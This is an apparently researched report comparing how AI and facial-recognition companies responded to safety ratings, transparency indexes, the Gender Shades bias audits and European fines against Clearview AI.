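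Ignoring the questionnaire had little direct effect on a company's score. If the reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, dropping from an A to zero on one of them would lower the domain grade by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07, a small part of the 0.52 that xAI lost. However, xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, so returning the questionnaire might have spared it a failing grade. The difference between a D- and an F is therefore very weak evidence of how safe a company is.

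Not answering the questionnaire may have hurt xAI more in governance, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta has not, but it got some credit for describing its policy in the questionnaire. xAI gave the reviewers nothing comparable, and its governance grade fell from D to F, which lowered its overall score by at most about 0.2. The unanswered questionnaire may not explain even that much, because Z.ai's governance grade also fell from D to F although Z.ai had returned the questionnaire. Missing answers in these two domains therefore probably explain no more than about half of xAI's decline. Missing answers about outside testing may also have lowered its score slightly in other domains.

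xAI may also have received too little credit for what it did publish. The institute's sheet on dangerous capabilities relies on the company's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025. By the cut-off date xAI had published its more informative card for Grok 4.20.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford University's index is narrower because its researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, not on whether their practices are safe. A company gets no credit for information it withholds, so the researchers treat its silence as a result rather than as missing data.

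*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, describes how the researchers choose indicators and companies, gather information, score it, and then ask the companies to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The Stanford team prepared the reports on the other six, which were Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. At least one of these six has cooperated with outside assessors in another way, as Anthropic has given government testers early access to its models.

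xAI and Midjourney scored 14 out of 100, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI reports that they share no information about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. In xAI's case this needs a qualification, because the Stanford team assessed Grok 3. By December 2025 xAI had published cards with safety results for three later models. The score may be fair to Grok 3, but it was out of date as a description of the company.

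*Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on a developers' blog, lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 95 for IBM, which ranked first. Both Chinese companies scored poorly even though they let people download their models.

The same post reports that the average score fell from 58 to 41 and that Meta lost 29 points, even though Meta had submitted a report. These drops partly reflect changes to the index, so they do not simply measure growing secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. All four scored low, and the other nine averaged about 50. The newcomers have no earlier scores, so the index cannot yet show whether they have become more open.

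### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis used a simpler measure of openness, which Reuters reported in October 2026. It counted how often nine large Chinese developers had published safety results for specific models. The Indian Express reports that of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 (3.6%) had such a result, and only nine (1.1%) had one by release.

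According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers reviewed model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted only figures or substantive findings about a named model, on subjects such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous abilities, and excluded general assurances. For example, DeepSeek states in a public document that it evaluates its models' safety and stages attacks on them, but a reader cannot link that statement to a result for any one release.

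The 3.6% figure makes the developers look worse than a count of their main models might. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released a model in ten sizes and published test results only for the largest would score 10%. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when publishing such tests was much less common, so it is a poor guide to what the companies do now. There is no comparable figure for American developers.

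The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of hacking, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how the firm counted releases. It is more worrying than the percentage because these tests matter most before a company releases weights it cannot recall.

SemiAnalysis warned readers against using its percentages to rank companies by safety, since the companies name and divide their releases differently. It also cautioned that someone may have run a test even if no published result can be found. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, but left most of its results anonymous. A customer choosing between the companies'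 models could therefore learn little from those tests.

### Whether the companies responded to their ratings

The table tracks four companies that have left at least one questionnaire unanswered. The July 2025 responses come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), when the index did not yet include Alibaba.

| Company | Questionnaire | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published information |
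|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Answered in 2025, not in 2026 | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | More model cards and a revised framework |
| Meta | No answer in July 2025, answered in 2026 | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | A fuller framework and a detailed safety report on its Muse Spark model |
| DeepSeek | No answer in July 2025 or in 2026 | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No dangerous-capability results for V4 |
| Alibaba | No answer in 2026 | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | More than other Chinese firms on its models' tendency to misbehave |

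Changes to the indicators explain little of this. The institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two under current harms, one on how companies handle serious incidents and one on military use. The indicators in the other five domains did not change.

The grading may have become stricter, though. The panel gained a new member, and grades for risk assessment fell at six of the eight companies in both editions. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+, although the 2026 reviewers praised their testing. Stricter reviewers seem a more likely explanation than worse performance by both companies. Small declines, such as Alibaba's, are therefore weak evidence that a company changed.

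Meta's rise is more convincing because it went against this trend. Its grades improved in four domains and fell only in current harms, where the panel cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta did disclose more, but the index was probably not the main reason. Meta reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and the institute links the company's change of attitude to that reorganisation. It also notes that Meta and four other companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

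xAI moved in both directions. It kept publishing model cards, largely because of new laws, while it stopped answering the institute. It doesn't seem to have explained why. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 grades, xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. Yet it had filled in the questionnaire for that same edition. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters, but neither did Anthropic, which had the best grade, so a missing comment reveals little about a company's openness.

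DeepSeek shows the least sign of having responded. It had published safety tests of R1 for *Nature*'s reviewers in September 2025, but the institute found no dangerous-capability tests in its documents on V4. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested V3.2, released in between, for safety at all. DeepSeek's silence may be political. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. That order would not necessarily cover a questionnaire from a nonprofit, and DeepSeek has answered journal reviewers and regulators.

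The institute may also lose what little influence it has over DeepSeek. The company was no longer among the ten most capable developers when the institute chose which firms to grade, but the institute said it would keep DeepSeek in the index for one more edition.

Ratings have had a clearer effect on companies that were already willing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute publishes questionnaire answers in full, so the public can now read Meta's description of a whistleblowing policy that Meta keeps private. Stanford's index prompted seven companies to write reports about their models. Cumming (2025), announcing the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, called the responses from five companies a win for transparency, though this was a modest gain from three in July. A bad grade has few consequences for companies that ignore raters unless customers, investors or legislators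 act on it.

### Whether ratings reward paperwork

Some evidence supports the common objection that a company can earn marks in ratings like these by writing policies it does not follow. The institute's reviewers considered xAI's safety thresholds "effectively non-binding" but still gave its framework a D, while they gave DeepSeek an F for having no framework. IBM topped Stanford's index with a score of 95 in the same month that it was not on METR's list of companies with published frontier safety policies. That score is not a measure of safety, though IBM may need such a policy less than companies that build the most powerful models.

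The objection applies especially to Chinese companies, because voluntary safety frameworks are mainly a Western practice. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the December 2025 reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain to make the comparison fairer. Even so, a developer that gives safety information only to a regulator will look worse than one that publishes the same information.

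The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can check what a company publishes but have to take private good conduct on trust. xAI's cards, for example, showed that Grok had become easier to hijack. Publishing nothing would have spared xAI that criticism without making anyone safer.

This argument supports counting specific results more than it supports counting policies, because outsiders can try to reproduce a named model's test score but not a promise to take risks seriously. SemiAnalysis counts only specific results. In this respect it is stricter than the AI Safety Index, which acknowledges that it must assume company reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

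The institute's reviewers consider models' safety benchmark results and the harm they have reportedly caused, as well as documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company. The index would be more useful if the institute also reported how much of each grade depends on missing information. Readers could then distinguish a company with a bad record, such as xAI on sexualised images, from one whose record outsiders cannot see.

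## Facial recognition: an audit that was repeated and a firm that defied fines

Two older cases involving software that analyses faces have longer records than the safety ratings do. In the first, researchers ran the same test on three companies' products in 2017 and again in 2018, and all three had improved by the second test. In the second, European regulators fined Clearview AI, a New York company, and ordered it to delete its photographs of people living in their countries, but its database kept growing.

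### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. None of the companies had submitted its product for audit. The researchers had black-box access in April and May 2017, through interfaces the companies offered to software developers generally.

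Earlier test sets consisted mostly of photographs of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well overall while doing badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software mislabelled.

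| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

An error rate of 35% is very poor, given that a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The problem was not apparent from the overall figures. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors.

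Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the African portraits varied more in lighting and pose than most of the European ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed people of many skin types. The gap remained, and every South African whom Microsoft's software misclassified was a darker-skinned woman. The researchers cautioned that skin tone might not be the whole cause, because the software may also have learned from too few examples of certain face shapes or hairstyles.

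Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so the audit was not fully independent of Microsoft, whose product did best. But that product's 20.8% error rate was still unflattering, and other developers could test the same products.

### How the three companies replied

Buolamwini sent the companies the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported them. The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* Q&A page reproduces the replies she received.

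IBM thanked the researchers and said it had spent the past nine months building a more accurate service with different training data. If so, the work began around May 2017, well before IBM received the results. IBM's chief scientist later said he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away", according to *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), an Associated Press report reprinted by Insurance Journal. IBM released the new version 66 days after the researchers sent their findings.

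Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing more. In June 2018 it announced that it had cut errors on people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that the company had widened its training and test data, collected more varied photographs and adjusted the classifier.

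Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018. It released a new version that summer, one day after Microsoft.

### The retest

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits. The researchers added two companies: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company that had publicly discussed the original study.

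| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. All these rates exclude faces that the software failed to detect, so they may understate how badly a product served some people. Buolamwini had begun this work after software detected her face only when she wore a white mask.

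The three audited companies clearly improved. Microsoft's software mislabelled about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018, a change far too large to be chance. The improvement also showed that dark skin did not physically prevent cameras and software from labelling faces correctly.

The companies could still have tuned their software to this test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the portraits, but the first paper described the collection in enough detail for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. IBM had put together a similar set for its own tests. The researchers acknowledged that the products might do worse on other faces.

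### What the comparison supports

It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini compared the three companies named in the first audit with two others, Amazon and Kairos. The named companies did better on darker-skinned women, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the comparison does not show how much those two changed.

The missing measurement matters because software for analysing faces was improving quickly everywhere. Among the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of about 22 percentage points, but estimating the audit's effect requires subtracting the fall that would have happened anyway. The 2018 results are consistent with Amazon's 2017 rate having been either 45% or 31%. If it was 45%, Amazon improved by about 14 points without being named, which would leave about eight or nine points attributable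 to the audit. If it was 31%, Amazon didn't improve at all, and the audit might account for all 22.

Even with that measurement, two companies would make a weak comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini had picked Amazon because of its police sales and Kairos because of its interest in the first study, so neither was typical of the companies that study left out. If the publicity also led Kairos to improve its product, the comparison would understate the audit's effect. The researchers accept that they cannot tell how fast the two added companies had improved, so the evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the audit had much more effect on the companies it named.

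They also stress that darker-skinned women benefited most. This pattern seems to fit the complaint, but it also fits a general upgrade, because the software had made the most errors on darker-skinned women and almost none on lighter-skinned men. At IBM, errors on darker-skinned women fell by about half, while errors on everyone else fell by more than 80%. That looks more like the general upgrade that IBM said was already under way than a fix aimed at the audit's main finding.

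The evidence that the audit influenced the company is stronger for Microsoft. It released its new version six months after receiving the results, its errors on darker-skinned women almost disappeared, and it cited the study when it announced the improvement. IBM also cited the study, but its nine-month head start suggests that the audit affected the timing or emphasis more than the decision to rebuild. Face++ is the hardest to judge because it improved the most and gave no explanation. Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language sources, so they could have missed a response in Chinese.

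### Amazon's objections

Amazon criticized the study the day after its publication in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, raised several objections, some stronger than others.

His main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which looks for the same person in different photographs. Amazon's software uses different models and training data for the two tasks. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington think tank, criticised journalists for confusing the two, which is fair for some of the coverage. A product that mistakes a woman for a man may still match her to the right photograph, and the audit did not measure how often Rekognition would have pointed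 police to the wrong suspect.

Buolamwini replied that recognition is one of several related tasks that all need oversight. Testifying to Congress in May 2019 (*Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*), she gave the example of police software that searches video for people by skin tone, which could automate racial profiling without identifying anybody. A group of researchers had already defended the study in an open letter. They wrote that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other" and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signatories when the letter appeared, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

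Later evidence gave the researchers' concern some support. In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though the gap varied greatly between algorithms. NIST did not test Amazon's algorithm, so the results do not show that Rekognition had this fault.

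Wood also objected that the researchers had not said what confidence threshold they used. A classifier can attach a confidence score to each answer, and a customer can ignore answers that score below a chosen threshold. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% when police used facial recognition. The audit accepted whichever label scored highest, however low the score.

IBM's results show how much this choice matters. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its new software, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. ITIF cited the 3.5% as a reason to doubt the original audit, but mistakenly compared it with the 17.0% from the retest. The lower error rate also leaves out the photographs that a high threshold excludes. In 2017 IBM's software had been less confident about darker-skinned women than about any other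 group, so a strict threshold would have excluded more of their photographs. Their error rate would then have fallen partly because the software gave no answer for those photographs.

Amazon's other objections are harder to check. Wood said the researchers had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. They had tested the version on sale that August, so their result was accurate for that date but may have been out of date when it was published. Wood also said Amazon had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. Amazon did not publish the error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity, while the audit grouped them by skin type. Wood said, too, that the researchers had ignored Amazon's offers to collaborate. Insurance Journal reports that Buolamwini had emailed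 Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. Her email came before the November improvements and may have contributed to them, but Amazon never said so.

### After the audits

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) returned to these products in *Saving Face* and warned that companies may fix only the tasks that someone has publicly audited. A company that gets better at labelling gender may not get better at estimating age or matching faces. They also argued that audits can harm the people they are meant to protect, partly because a fairer test or training set needs more photographs of those people. IBM had responded to the criticism by collecting a million photographs of varied faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without asking the people in them.

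The companies later did more than improve accuracy. In June 2020, during protests in the US over police violence against black people, IBM left the facial recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had regulated it, and in 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the gender-labelling feature. The audits had given campaigners figures to cite, but the protests are the more likely reason for the timing of the 2020 decisions.

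### How the New York Times exposed Clearview

Clearview AI built its whole business on collecting photographs without consent, as IBM had done to fix a product. The company copied pictures of people from social networks and other websites, turned each face into a string of numbers, and sold access to the collection. A customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the software returns other pictures of the same person with links to where they appeared, which often reveal the person's name.

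Hardly anyone outside law enforcement knew this until January 2020, when Kashmir Hill described the company in the *New York Times*. Clearview said at the time that it had more than three billion images and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its software in the previous year. Hill relied on public records and interviews with police officers and investors because the company at first would not talk to her. Its website listed a Manhattan address that did not exist. The one employee she could find on LinkedIn was the chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, using a false name.

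Clearview ignored Hill's calls and emails for about a month while watching her. She had asked several officers to run her photograph through the app, and company representatives soon phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the press. Clearview later said its software had flagged the searches as unusual. The company's calls to the officers showed that a private company could see whom the police were looking for. Clearview eventually hired a spokeswoman, and Ton-That gave Hill an interview.

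Clearview had presented its product as a tool for law enforcement. In February 2020, BuzzFeed News obtained leaked internal records showing that people at large retailers, banks and other private companies had used it too.

### The European fines

Five European data protection authorities fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024. All five objected that the company had collected people's faces without their knowledge and without a lawful basis.

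| Authority | Year announced | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed, and the case returned to a lower tribunal in October 2025 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not file an objection and called the decision unenforceable |

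The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting the faces of people in their countries and to delete those it had. They had little leverage, as the French case shows. In November 2021 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave the company two months to comply, but it did not reply. The CNIL then imposed the fine and threatened another €100,000 for each day of delay. When Clearview still sent no proof that it had complied, the CNIL added the €5.2 million. These penalties depended on the company being willing to pay or having assets in France to seize.

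Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers in the EU. DeepSeek made a similar argument to the Italian regulator in 2025. Ton-That also said that the deletion order was impossible to carry out because nobody could tell from a photograph on the internet whether a person lived in France. This is partly true, but Clearview could have used locations recorded in the image files, or the websites the pictures came from, to remove many of them. In the US it did agree to try to filter out photographs from Illinois.

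Clearview contested only the British decision, at first successfully. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company served only foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the reach of the data protection law. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, holding that the Information Commissioner did have jurisdiction. It sent the case back for a decision on the company's remaining arguments, so the fine was still unpaid and in dispute more than three years after it was imposed.

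The EU fines and the extra French penalty total about €96 million, and there is no public record that Clearview has paid any of it. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that the database held more than 30 billion images, ten times the 2020 figure, and that it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, also sought to hold managers responsible by filing a criminal complaint against them and Clearview. Authorities can act more easily against a manager who travels to Europe than against a company with no assets there.

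### The American settlements

Clearview changed more in response to an American lawsuit. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued it under an Illinois law that forbids companies to collect a person's faceprint, a numerical description of the face, without written consent. The law lets individuals sue for damages of $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. If a court had awarded the lower sum for only a million residents, Clearview would have owed $1 billion.

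In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to stop offering free trials to individual officers without their employers' approval. It did not admit wrongdoing.

The settlement restricted sales that Clearview had already largely given up. When the lawsuits began in 2020, the company told a court that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. The settlement turned that promise into an order that a judge could enforce. This was a gain, because the company could otherwise have returned to those customers. But Clearview kept its database and could still carry on its main business of selling to the federal government and to police in the other 49 states. In September 2025 US Immigration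 and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with it worth several million dollars.

In March 2025, a federal judge approved an unusual settlement in a separate class action for damages. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. They will get more money if the company does well. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected, partly because the settlement did not restrict what Clearview does.

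### Why the outcomes differed

Microsoft could satisfy its critics by retraining one feature, which also made the product more accurate overall and so easier to sell. Microsoft and IBM also had many other customers to reassure, and the audit had ranked them against their competitors. Clearview could not satisfy the European regulators by improving its software, because they objected to the collection it was selling. Obeying them would have meant losing a large part of its database, while by defying them it lost little beyond European customers, which it said it did not have. In Illinois, courts could make the company pay, and the groups that sued in 2020 asked for something it could do without.

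Clearview accepted some kinds of outside assessment. In the autumn of 2021 it voluntarily submitted its algorithm to NIST's accuracy tests, where it ranked among the best, and publicised the results. That same autumn, it did not answer the French regulator's order.
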